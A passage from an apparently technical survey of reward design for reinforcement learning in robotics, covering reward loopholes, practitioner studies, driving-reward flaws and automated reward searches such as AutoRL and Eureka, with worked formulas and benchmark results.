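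The DeepMind post made the reward sound proportional to height, as one of its authors acknowledged in a comment on the copy at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The author explained that the agent received a fixed reward for grasping whenever the brick's bottom face was more than 3 centimetres up. Extra height earned nothing, so flipping the brick where it lay was the easiest way to collect the reward.

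Popov and colleagues wanted to reward grasping, but their simulator measured height. They reasoned that a brick 3 centimetres above the table must be in the gripper, but the brick's bottom face can be that high without a grasp. This error was in a shaping term, so a success-only reward would not have contained it. They found it because they could watch the policy in a video. A subtler error might only have lowered the success rate, giving them less reason to suspect the reward.

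### How practitioners tune rewards

Most designers find such mistakes by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy, look at the result and edit the reward. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Half had most recently worked on a robotics task. Twenty-two of the 24 had refined their latest reward by trial and error, and 15 said they had shaped it.

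Eighteen respondents judged a reward by watching the trained agent, and 15 by plotting some measure of performance. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving before its performance was satisfactory. Respondents therefore often changed the reward to help a particular agent learn, as well as to describe the task more accurately. The survey is small and its respondents volunteered, so the exact proportions mean little, but its main finding agrees with an earlier review of driving research by some of the same authors.

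### Rewards that suit only one learner

Tuning a reward against one learning algorithm can produce a reward that works only with that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* to a learner if some other reward does worse with that learner but better across a wider range of learners.

Booth and colleagues tested for this in Singh and colleagues' world of food and water, where fitness is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger and a thirsty agent cannot eat. Each reward was again four numbers, this time chosen from nine possible values. Removing obviously wrong rewards left 5,196 candidates. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each one, then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates) and trained again.

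The ranking of the rewards changed greatly between settings, so how well a reward works depends on the setting. The correlations between rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With one reward, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger over their training when the discount factor was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

Booth and colleagues compared algorithms using 107 rewards written by human experts, because training with neural networks took longer. They trained agents on each reward with Q-learning and three deep learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Rank correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for PPO and A2C. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain measure of success, with no shaping.

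With the most extreme reward in this comparison, DDQN scored 232,055 and A2C scored 107. Booth and colleagues chose this reward for its large gap, so chance probably exaggerated the difference. When they repeated the test with 30 new agents per algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, still a ninefold difference.

Their appendix contains a more hopeful result. When they retested rewards with 1,000 agents each, the reward that had ranked first with a discount factor of 0.99 did as well as or better than the original top-ranked rewards at 0.8 and 0.5. With a higher learning rate, however, it did clearly worse than another reward. Some rewards therefore carry over to other settings, and ten agents per reward may be too few to identify the best one. The noise from such small samples would also lower the rank correlations, so the rankings are probably more closely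 related than the correlations suggest.

The reward design problem is to find the best reward for one training procedure, so a team that never changes its procedure loses nothing by overfitting the reward to it. Overfitting becomes a problem when someone trains for longer, changes a setting or reuses the reward in another project. Such reuse is common, and 15 of the 24 practitioners had started from a reward that somebody else had written. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the algorithm used to tune the reward has an advantage.

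### Watching experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward for the same world. Each participant had an hour to choose four reward values, an algorithm and its settings. They received 40 dollars, with a bonus of 10 dollars for the ten best agents. The study called the participants experts, which overstates the experience of some of them. Seventeen were doctoral students, seven were undergraduates, and passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. The first 12 participants struggled with a 36-square grid, so the other 18 used a 16-square one.

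All the available algorithms could learn this task from the success measure alone, but 97 per cent of participants still shaped their rewards. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

Booth and colleagues computed near-optimal policies for the submitted rewards, so that poor learning could not affect the results. They found that 83 per cent of the rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent did when the two were in opposite corners. Although participants had only four numbers to choose, more than half of them wrote a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout.

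The usual cause was the same mistake as in the hovering example. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a matching value. Being hungry but not thirsty seems better than being hungry and thirsty, so they gave it a moderate positive reward, which the agent could collect indefinitely by staying at the water and drinking. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither, and the best policy under this reward never goes to eat.

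Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time. One of them noted that an agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", yet still submitted a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. That reward failed when the food was far away.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) overfitted their rewards, meaning that at least one reward they had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure is less convincing because, with several rejected rewards and three algorithms to compare, some participants would meet this test by chance. Still, one participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN for one that scored about 1,000.

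Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only one toy world. A researcher with weeks instead of an hour would probably catch an agent that never eats. But a robot reward may have a dozen terms instead of four, and nobody can compute the best policy under that reward to check it.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published work contains similar errors. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. They judged that at least 13 used shaped rewards, such as rewards for staying in the centre of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight. These habits are usually good, but a car sometimes has to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. They studied eight of the 13 in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true objective or discussed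 whether the shaping was safe.

One test, which needs no training, compares the return of a parked car with that of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine papers gave enough information for the calculation. In seven of them, the crash had the higher return, because the rewards for progress outweighed the penalty for the collision.

A second test asks how much risk a reward accepts. Let $p$ be the probability of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

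$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1 - p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

For example, if parking is worth 0, arriving 1 and crashing −9, then $p$ is 0.9, and the reward favours driving even if nearly one trip in ten ends in a crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards favours driving with about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real safety standards don't apply to it.

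Keeping a crash penalty low throughout training makes the final policy too tolerant of crashes. A designer might still consider a low penalty necessary, because a realistic one can teach a policy that still drives badly to stay parked, and then it never improves. A manipulation robot with a heavy penalty for knocking over the cabinet could likewise learn to keep its distance. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the policy improves.

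All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect this is why they found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, because designers notice a car that drives in circles and fix the reward. Trial and error is less likely to reveal that a reward penalizes crashes too little, because a policy can look competent and still crash far too often.

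### When a dense reward is worth writing

For manipulation, the main obstacle is the time and work needed for each correction to the reward. Popov and colleagues estimate that training on their composite reward would take nearly 10 hours on 16 physical robots. Training on ten versions of the reward would therefore take the same robots about four days, not counting the time to reset the bricks. Each version also needs measurements of the objects, and a new task needs new terms and another round of tuning.

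Handwritten rewards work much better in simulated locomotion. If the task is to run forward, the simulator can measure the robot's speed at every step, so a reward for speed is already dense and requires few guesses about intermediate stages. Training runs can go in parallel, and falls do no damage. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid, notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used direct shaping terms, without the guarantee that potentials provide. Designers still have to check the resulting behaviour. One simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to a flaw in the simulator.

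Some manipulation tasks are nearly as convenient. Popov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two physical robots learned to pull a door open in about two hours. The reward had just two terms, the distance from the arm to the handle and the distance of the door from its target angle, much like those in the drawer formula. But each arm had a fixed hook instead of fingers, so it didn't have to learn to grasp, and the arm and the door started from the same position every time.

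## Searching for a reward by the success of the policy it trains

Practitioners who tune a reward by trial and error are running the outer loop of the reward design problem by hand. A program can automate this loop by proposing a few rewards, training a policy on each, and measuring each policy's fitness. It then keeps the reward whose policy scored highest and uses the scores to choose the next batch.

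For example, a search might choose $w$ between 0 and 10 in the drawer reward $-d + wx$ (the numbers here are invented). The first round tries 1, 4 and 9, and the trained policies open the drawer in 5, 48 and 30 of 100 rollouts. Because 4 did best, the second round tries 3, 5 and 6, which give 41, 62 and 57 successes. The search then stops and returns $w = 5$, after six complete training runs.

The search treats everything between the reward and the score as a black box, so $F$ can be a simulator's success flag or a person's verdict. But each score costs a full training run, and a run yields only one number. (Gradient methods try to extract more from each run by looking inside the training process.)

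### Evolving formulas and tuning weights

Testing every candidate was feasible in the world of food and water, but it soon becomes impractical. A reward with six weights and ten possible values for each has a million candidates, so later searches had to be selective.

*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) evolves reward formulas. Genetic programming keeps a population of formulas, makes new ones by altering one formula or swapping parts between two, and discards those that score badly. It could turn $-d + 5x$ into $-d^2 + 5x$, or add a term for the gripper's speed, so the designer doesn't have to choose the form of the reward in advance. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, this freedom meant that early program searches needed many evaluations and therefore a lot of computation. Ma and colleagues, however, group the 2010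 paper with methods that only adjust the parameters of a given template, which seems inconsistent with its title.

A group at Google did restrict itself to a template. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a wheeled robot to drive through offices with a laser scanner. In one task it drove to a nearby point, and its fitness was the probability of arriving. The designers supplied six reward terms:

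$$R = \theta_1 + \theta_2(-\text{distance to goal}) + \theta_3(\text{collision}) + \theta_4(-\text{turning speed}) + \theta_5(\text{clearance}) + \theta_6(\text{goal reached})$$

The first term is a constant for every step, clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the collision and goal terms are 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. AutoRL searched for the six weights. It drew the first 100 sets at random, and an optimiser then chose each new set based on the scores so far. It trained 1,000 policies, 100 at a time, for 5 million steps each. A second search kept the winning reward fixed and varied the size of the neural networks, but it ranked the networks by return instead of fitness. Chiang and colleagues say that training 1,000 agents takes 12 days.

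In the other task the robot followed a path, and its fitness was the fraction of waypoints it reached. The results were as follows:

| Task and measure | Comparison policy | AutoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to a point, fitness in the training building | 0.54 (hand-tuned) | 0.90 |
| Driving to a point, success in three new buildings | 86.5% (hand-tuned) | 89% |
| Following a path, fitness in the training building | 0.26 (no reward search) | 0.56 |
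| Following a path, success in three new buildings | 88.3% (hand-tuned) | 98.7% |

For driving to a point, a large advantage in training shrank to 2.5 percentage points in the new buildings. But the hand-tuned policy kept switching between forward and reverse, a twirling motion that made its routes longer and left it unable to see obstacles behind it. On a physical robot, the AutoRL path-following policy drove an 80-metre route three times without a collision.

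The weights look odd, with a reward of about 16 for reaching the goal and a penalty of only 0.12 for a collision. The search could settle on them because its objective counted arrivals, so a collision mattered only if it stopped the robot from arriving. For path following, the distance at which a waypoint counts as reached appears in both the fitness formula and the list of tuned parameters. Taken literally, this means the search could have raised its score by increasing that distance, so the success rates in new buildings are better evidence than the rise from 0.26 to 0.56.

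### When every candidate fails

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied AutoRL to four simulated bodies that had to walk or stand up. They re-weighted the three or four terms of each task's standard reward, such as progress, effort and staying upright, and scored the policies by distance travelled or height reached. They again trained up to 1,000 agents on 100 workers. For comparison, they also searched over the settings of the learning algorithm, such as its learning rate, while keeping the reward fixed.

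With the learning algorithm SAC, tuning the reward beat tuning the algorithm's settings on all four tasks, and by 489 per cent on the humanoid, the hardest task. With PPO, tuning the reward did better on only two of the four. So for a given amount of computation, tuning the reward isn't always better than tuning the learner.

The standing-up task shows that the outer loop of a black-box search can suffer from sparse feedback, just as the inner loop does. A natural success test would be whether the humanoid reaches a height of about 1.4 metres, but few of the trained agents did. Many levelled off at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned to sit up or rise onto one knee. A success-only fitness function would score all of these agents zero, so the optimiser couldn't distinguish a promising reward from a useless one. Faust and colleagues avoided this by scoring height. The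 navigation search could use a sparse objective because some of its goals were close and easy to reach.

### Eureka, step by step

AutoRL can only weigh terms that somebody has written. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4, write the whole reward as a program. One search runs like this:

1. A script copies the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the policy observes, without any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code with a short description of the task, such as "To open the cabinet door".
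2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently. Each must return the total reward and also the separate value of every term. Some programs crash, but in every task at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. PPO trains one policy on each working program, using settings that suited the benchmark's handwritten reward.
4. The fitness function scores the policies, and the algorithm picks the best program of the round.
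5. The algorithm lists how each term of that program, and the fitness, changed over the course of training. It adds some general advice, for example to rewrite the reward if success stays near zero, and to rescale or drop a term whose value hardly moves.
6. GPT-4 reads the program and this feedback and writes 16 new programs.

Steps 2 to 6 run for five rounds. GPT-4 receives only the latest program and its feedback, but the algorithm keeps the best program from all rounds and returns it at the end. Because a search can get stuck on a poor idea early, Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each from scratch. They then trained five new policies on the final reward and reported the average, so the published scores don't depend on the single training run that scored best in the search.

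GPT-4 receives feedback on each reward term because a fitness score can show that a policy failed but not why. When Ma and colleagues removed this feedback and gave GPT-4 only the fitness values, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. They also found that two rounds of 16 programs, with revision in between, did better than 32 first attempts.

### A revised reward for a kettle

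One of the published revisions starts from a reward that a person wrote. Two simulated hands have to lift a kettle and a bucket and bring them together to pour. Let $D_R$ be the summed distance from the five right fingertips to the kettle's handle, $D_L$ the same for the left hand and the bucket's handle, and $s$ the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket's handle. The handwritten reward was

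$$R_{\text{old}} = 1 + u - D_R - D_L, \qquad u = 0.5 - 2s \text{ if } D_R \text{ and } D_L \text{ are both below } 0.7, \text{ else } 0.$$

Policies trained on it succeeded 11 per cent of the time. In the training run that produced the feedback, success never rose above 1 per cent, $u$ averaged 0.03, and $D_L$ averaged 0.88. GPT-4 replied with

$$R_{\text{new}} = 5u' - 3\big(1 - e^{-0.1 D_R}\big) - 2\big(1 - e^{-0.1 D_L}\big), \qquad u' = 1 - 2s \text{ under the same condition, else } 0.$$

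Success rose to 91 per cent, probably because the old reward gave the left hand little incentive to take hold of the bucket. With the spout 30 centimetres away, meeting the condition lowered $u$ from 0 to −0.1, whereas the same step earns 2 under the new reward. The new formula also gives the distance between spout and bucket far more weight relative to the position of the fingers.

GPT-4's explanations can't always be trusted, even when the score goes up. In another revision, for a hand that turns an object, GPT-4 added a penalty meant to discourage spinning the object too fast. The penalty was $e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$ for spin speeds $\omega$ above 5. This is largest just above the limit and practically zero at a speed of 6, so fast spinning is barely penalized. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 consecutive successes, which may have been chance, and the search kept the new version. A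 black-box search evaluates a reward by the policy it trains, without checking whether the code matches its comments.

### Results on 29 tasks

Most of Eureka's 29 simulated tasks involve manipulation. Twenty use a pair of human-like hands to do things such as open a pen or catch an object, and three more use either a single hand or an arm that opens a cabinet. The rest include balancing, flying and running.

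Ma and colleagues state that Eureka's rewards outperformed the handwritten ones on 83 per cent of the tasks, or 24 of 29. According to the detailed results, the 24 include ties. Eureka matched or beat the handwritten reward on all nine general tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. An earlier method, in which the language model could only fill in a template, did worse on the harder tasks, although its template borrowed terms from the handwritten rewards.

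For the general tasks, the results use a score that compares three policies:

$$\text{score} = \frac{F_{\text{Eureka}} - F_{\text{direct}}}{|F_{\text{human}} - F_{\text{direct}}|}$$

Here $F_{\text{direct}}$ is the fitness of a policy trained on the fitness function itself. If training on $F$ works about as well as training on the handwritten reward, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes very large. On the cabinet task, where an arm had to pull a drawer open by at least 39 centimetres, one of Eureka's rewards scored 11.98. Success rates can't exceed 1, so those from the handwritten reward and direct training differed by at most 8 percentage points. To stop such cases from dominating the average, Ma and colleagues first limited every score to between 0 and 3. They report a mean improvement of 52 per cent over the handwritten rewards.

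The winning cabinet reward is close to the drawer formula in its ingredients:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 20d} + e^{-20(d_1 + d_2)} + e^{20x}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances from the two fingers to the handle. The first two terms can never exceed 1 each. The last is 1 for a shut drawer, about 20 at 15 centimetres and about 2,400 at 39, so once the drawer moves, pulling it further outweighs everything else. Few people would write such a steep reward, and it had a negative correlation (−0.30) with the handwritten one.

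On the two-handed tasks, $F$ is nearly always a yes-or-no test of success, so training on it directly means training on a sparse reward. Over all 20 tasks together, Eureka's rewards produced higher success rates than direct training did. Each final policy had the same amount of training, but direct training was not given the extra computing time that Eureka used for its search. The policies also started untrained, whereas Li and colleagues later used a binary reward to improve policies that were already trained.

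### Four hundred trainings per task

Each task requires five searches, each with five rounds of 16 programs. That makes 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 training runs, or somewhat fewer because programs that crash never reach training. This is practical in simulation, where each search took less than a day on a machine with eight GPUs, so a task took less than five days.

On physical robots, this search would take weeks or months. Popov and colleagues estimate that one training run on the brick-stacking task would take 16 robots nearly 10 hours, so 400 runs would take about five and a half months. The door task takes two robots two hours per run, so 400 runs would take 33 days. Scoring the policies would add to this. If each of the 400 policies needs 100 ten-second rollouts, the rollouts alone take more than four and a half days, not counting the time to reset the scene between them.

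Researchers therefore search in simulation and move only the result to a robot. The simulator must resemble the real task closely enough for the winning reward to train a policy that works outside the simulator. DrEureka, an extension of Eureka, addresses part of this problem. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, DrEureka also asks the language model for safe, smooth motion during the reward search. It then finds how far the simulator's physics can vary before the policy fails, and the language model sets ranges for properties such as friction and mass for further training. Only the final policies run on the real robot.

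### Searching without access to the fitness function

Eureka needs a fitness function that a computer can query hundreds of times, which may not be available for tasks like driving well or pouring neatly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls a search *supervised* if it uses the benchmark's score, and *unsupervised* if it has no access to that score and relies on someone or something else to judge the rollouts.

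A person can also judge the trained policy. Text2Reward lets a user watch videos of the policy and type comments, which a language model uses to revise the reward. REvolve shows people pairs of videos, asks which is better, and converts their choices into ratings like those used in chess. Ma and colleagues tried a version of Eureka in which a person's comments replaced the automatic feedback. The task was to make a simulated humanoid run, and the person described its movement in everyday language, for instance saying that it was hopping on one foot. The language model wrote one reward per round instead of 16. A large majority of 20 people preferred the resulting gait to the one from ordinary Eureka, although the preferred gait was slightly slower.

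People get tired of watching videos, so other methods replace them with a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and responds in text. RDA has such a model split the instruction into subtasks and rate a policy's progress on each from still frames of a rollout. The reward with the best average rating goes into the next round, where the model may also revise the list of subtasks.

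*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applied the idea to a racing game, without any fitness function during the search. A language model writes reward terms from a description of the car's observations and controls. After training, a vision-language model describes clips of two cars at a time, and a language model picks the better one. A statistical model named after Bradley and Terry turns these choices into a ranking. It gives each policy a strength $s$ and assumes that

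$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

The strengths that best fit the recorded choices determine the winner, and a person then comments on that one policy. This takes very little human time, but it makes the search depend on what the model can detect in a clip.

### Six methods under equal budgets

Each of these methods came with its own tasks, language model and learning algorithm, so their published results are hard to compare. BIRD, the benchmark in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, implements 14 published methods in one framework and compares six of them. Eureka and RDA are two of the six. The others are:

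- REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards and breeds new ones within each. The benchmark used its automated version, with a score in place of human preferences.
- RF-Agent, which arranges the rewards it has tried in a tree and decides which branch to extend.
- R\*, which moves terms from one reward to another and refits their numerical parameters.
- CARD, which revises a single reward at a time.

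Five methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, and CARD trained four policies. One language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards. The 21 simulated tasks came from four collections: ten tasks for a single arm (Meta-World), five simple control tasks, four in which a robot cares for a person (Assistax), and two for a humanoid.

REvolve did best overall and fell behind only on the humanoid tasks, where RDA led. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. RDA, the only unsupervised method, was erratic on the care and humanoid tasks. Its judge can easily determine from a picture whether a button is down, but bathing a patient properly depends partly on things a picture doesn't show, such as the force of contact.

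The supervised methods also had more help than a designer could give them on a new task. They ranked candidates by success rate on Meta-World, but on the other three collections they used the return each trained policy earned under the benchmark's handwritten dense reward. The language model did not have access to that reward, but the search used its values to choose among candidates.

The choice of learner affects such comparisons too. The Meta-World experiments used a deliberately modest version of PPO, because a stronger algorithm learned several of the tasks from almost any sensible reward. The differences between search methods therefore matter most when the learner is weak.

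Forty training runs of a million steps each are a small amount of training by the standards of this field. A humanoid search took an average of about 24 hours on one graphics processor. The drawer arm, at 20 steps per second, would have to move continuously for 23 days to complete 40 million steps.

### What later rounds add

All the methods gained less and less from additional rounds. The researchers suggest that most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjust the weights. If so, the last rounds of a Eureka search do roughly what AutoRL did, with a language model as the optimiser.

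They also divided a budget of 16 Eureka candidates into anything from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The division made no difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. A single round of 16 did worst on the other three, which were picking up and placing an object, inserting a peg and opening a drawer. Pushing, one of the seven, did better with a single round, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Ma and colleagues had found revision indispensable on their tasks. The newer result limits that claim to tasks that the first batch of rewards doesn't already solve, which may be a smaller group now that language models write better first attempts.

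Revision rarely brought the rewards closer to the handwritten ones. The researchers tracked the distance between the two for four methods on ten Meta-World tasks, using a measure that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds, the distance clearly shrank in one of the 40 method-task combinations and grew in ten.

### Thirty design choices

To find out which parts of these methods matter, the researchers switched 30 features on one at a time in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever they applied, and measured the effect on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

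- using the policy from the point in training where its return on the candidate reward was highest, not the policy from the end of training;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the search.

With 30 comparisons at the usual level of confidence, about one feature would seem to help by luck even if none did, so one of the four apparent benefits may be luck. The other 26 features include some that their inventors considered essential. Showing the language model the environment's source code, the first step of Eureka, made no clear difference. Neither did feedback on separate reward terms, although removing it cut the average score by more than a quarter in Ma and colleagues' tests. The two studies, three years apart, used different tasks and language models. A stronger model may need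 less help of this kind, but this is a guess because the researchers did not test other language models.

The ablations also do not show why REvolve did best. Its most distinctive features are a large population of surviving rewards and the division of that population into islands, and neither clearly helped the other methods.

### ERA-U and ERA-S

The researchers then tried to build a better method from simple parts. They started from RDA and changed one feature, or one linked group, at a time, testing each version on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not mastered. They stopped at the 24th version, called ERA-U, which scored 0.21 higher than RDA on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds five things to RDA:

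- the language model describes its design before writing the code;
- the search uses the policy from the peak of its own return;
- the judge gives a continuous score, twice, instead of a coarse one;
- the judge also sees numerical data about the state of the robot and objects;
- the search keeps its current reward unless a new one beats it.

ERA-S is the same method, except that it ranks the candidates by the benchmark's handwritten reward (or by success, on Meta-World) instead of the judge's rating.

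Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. The order stayed the same without the tasks used in development, so it is unlikely that the recipes merely fit those tasks. Every method got full marks on one task. Of the other 20, ERA-S had the highest average on nine and earlier methods had the highest on seven.

ERA-U did better than most supervised methods without access to the benchmark score, which is encouraging for tasks that have no fitness function. But choosing which of the 24 versions to keep still relied on that score, so development required a fitness function. Human ratings of the same policies also showed that a high score does not guarantee acceptable behaviour.

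### Rejecting rewards before training

CARD tests whether a new reward ranks stored successes above stored failures. This could save most of the compute a search uses if it caught bad rewards reliably, but it can catch only mistakes that some earlier policy has already made, and it can't start until an earlier policy has succeeded. In the hovering example, hovering earns 7.8 and a success earns 4.6. If the store contains a hovering rollout, CARD rejects the reward without training anything. If the arm never reached the handle in any of the stored failures, they earn nothing, the success ranks first, and the reward passes.

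In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD used about a tenth as many training steps as the other methods. It performed worse, but by less than the difference in compute would suggest. Most of the saved steps come from training one candidate per round instead of eight, so screening can't account for much of the saving. On the simple control tasks, which have no success flag, CARD's screening test passed every reward.

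For some of the versions that led to ERA-U, the researchers also tried a looser test, which checked whether each new reward scored an expert's rollout higher than a random policy's. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, so they dropped it. Claude Opus 5 evidently doesn't write rewards that score random motion above expert behavior. Its mistakes are subtler, and catching them requires testing rewards on failed rollouts that resemble successful ones.

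The Gran Turismo study filters candidate rewards without success labels. It trains policies only with the rewards that agree best with preferences from earlier rounds, so the quality of the filter is limited by the quality of the model that produced those preferences.

Other methods reduce the training needed to test each candidate reward. LaRes trains several policies at once on shared experience, recalculating the reward of every stored step under each candidate. This resembles hindsight replay, with a new reward in place of a new goal. ROSKA starts each policy from a blend of the previous best policy and a random one, while RDA and both ERA recipes start from the previous best policy itself. The drawer arm would then not have to find the handle again for every candidate. But a candidate's score would no longer depend on its reward alone. A reward given only for pulling could score very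 well in the fourth round, when the starting policy already grasps the handle, even if an untrained arm would learn nothing from it.

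## Learning a reward by gradients through policy training

During policy training, the reward determines each update to the policy, and the updates determine how often the arm succeeds. If these steps are differentiable, the outer loop can use the chain rule to compute how a small change in the reward would affect the success rate, then follow that gradient. A black-box search gets only a single score from each training run, which doesn't show which way to change the reward.

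### Two levels of optimisation

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, as before, and let $\phi$ be the parameters of the reward model, such as the weights of a neural network that outputs a reward for each state and action. $J(\theta)$ is the policy's average return under the sparse reward, and $\tilde J(\theta, \phi)$ is its average return under the learned one. The *bilevel* problem is

$$\max_\phi \; J\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\phi) \in \arg\max_\theta \tilde J(\theta, \phi)$$

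This is the reward design problem with $J$ in place of $F$, and the two levels are its inner and outer loops. With a success-only reward, $J$ is the success rate, except that discounting gives less credit for late successes.

By the chain rule, the outer gradient, or *hypergradient*, is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi} = \nabla_\theta J(\theta^*) \cdot \frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}$$

Here $\nabla_\theta J$ is the ordinary policy gradient for the sparse reward. The term $d\theta^*/d\phi$ measures how the trained policy changes with the learned reward. It is difficult to compute because training takes thousands of updates, and gradient methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

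*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) avoided this difficulty by using a planning agent instead of training a policy. At each step the agent looked a few moves ahead in a model of its world, scored each action by the reward it expected to follow, and usually took the action with the highest score. Its behaviour therefore depended directly on the reward parameters, and differentiating a plan takes a calculation much like planning. The algorithm could improve the reward during a single lifetime of the agent, without starting again for each candidate reward.

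They tested this on the bird that hunts for worms. With an accurate model, a better reward again helped only birds that planned too few steps ahead to reach the worm. Birds whose model left out the walls between the corridors still reached the best possible performance, because their reward could take a separate value for every observation and action, but learning took more than ten times as long.

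### One policy update at a time

A neural network policy does change through training, so Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, differentiate through a single update. The policy first learns from the sum of the sparse and learned rewards:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \sum_t \big(G_t + G_t^\phi\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

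$G_t$ is the discounted sparse reward from step $t$ onwards, $G_t^\phi$ is the same sum for the learned reward, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the old parameters $\theta$ count as fixed, only $G_t^\phi$ depends on $\phi$, so

$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\phi} = \alpha \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\phi G_t^\phi$$

Multiplying by the gradient of the sparse return at the new policy gives

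$$\nabla_\phi J(\theta') = \alpha \sum_t \big[\nabla J(\theta') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]\,\nabla_\phi G_t^\phi$$

The square bracket contains one number for each action, which is positive if making that action more likely would raise the sparse return. The update to $\phi$ increases the learned rewards that follow actions with positive numbers and reduces those that follow actions with negative ones.

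Estimating $\nabla J(\theta')$ directly would require rollouts from the new policy. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the old policy's rollouts and reweight each action by how much more or less likely it is under the new policy. The policy and the reward model therefore learn from the same data in one training run, whereas Eureka needs up to 400 runs per task.

Adding the method to a standard learning algorithm improved the average score on all 15 Atari video games tested, by more than 10 per cent on nine. The reported score for each game is the best from several settings of the method, while the standard algorithm kept its default settings, so the comparison favours the learned reward. In another test, five simulated bodies learned to move but received the usual reward only as a sum every 20 steps. The learned reward helped on four and made the four-legged "Ant" worse. This test is fairer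 because the settings were not tuned separately for each body.

In a further experiment, the policy received only the learned reward. It did about as well as with both rewards on three of the bodies, worse on one and better on one. The learned reward had evidently captured much of what the task required. It was also available at every step, unlike the delayed rewards.

### Why the outer gradient needs successes

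Unlike a delayed reward, which arrives in every rollout, a success-only reward may never arrive. In that case the outer gradient, like the ordinary policy gradient, has no reward signal.

Take an invented example with one parameter for the policy and one for the reward. In each rollout the arm either pulls the handle, with probability $p = \text{sigmoid}(\theta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, or does nothing. A pull always opens the drawer, so $J(\theta) = p$. The learned reward pays $w$ for a pull, and the policy trains on this reward alone. With a step size of 1, the average update is

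$$\theta' = \theta + w\,p(1-p)$$

Writing $p'$ for the probability of a pull after the update, the outer gradient is

$$\frac{dJ(\theta')}{dw} = p'(1-p') \times p(1-p)$$

At $w = 0$ the update leaves the policy unchanged, so the two factors are equal:

| $\theta$ | Chance of a pull | Gradient of success with respect to $\theta$ | Outer gradient with respect to $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
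| −5 | 0.67% | 0.0066 | 0.000044 |
| −10 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 |

At $\theta = -10$, the sparse reward's gradient is tiny, and the outer gradient is its square, about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Both are averages over infinitely many rollouts, but a real arm with this policy would pull the handle about once in 22,000 rollouts. In a batch without a pull, every sparse return is zero, so the estimate of $\nabla J$ is zero and the reward model doesn't change.

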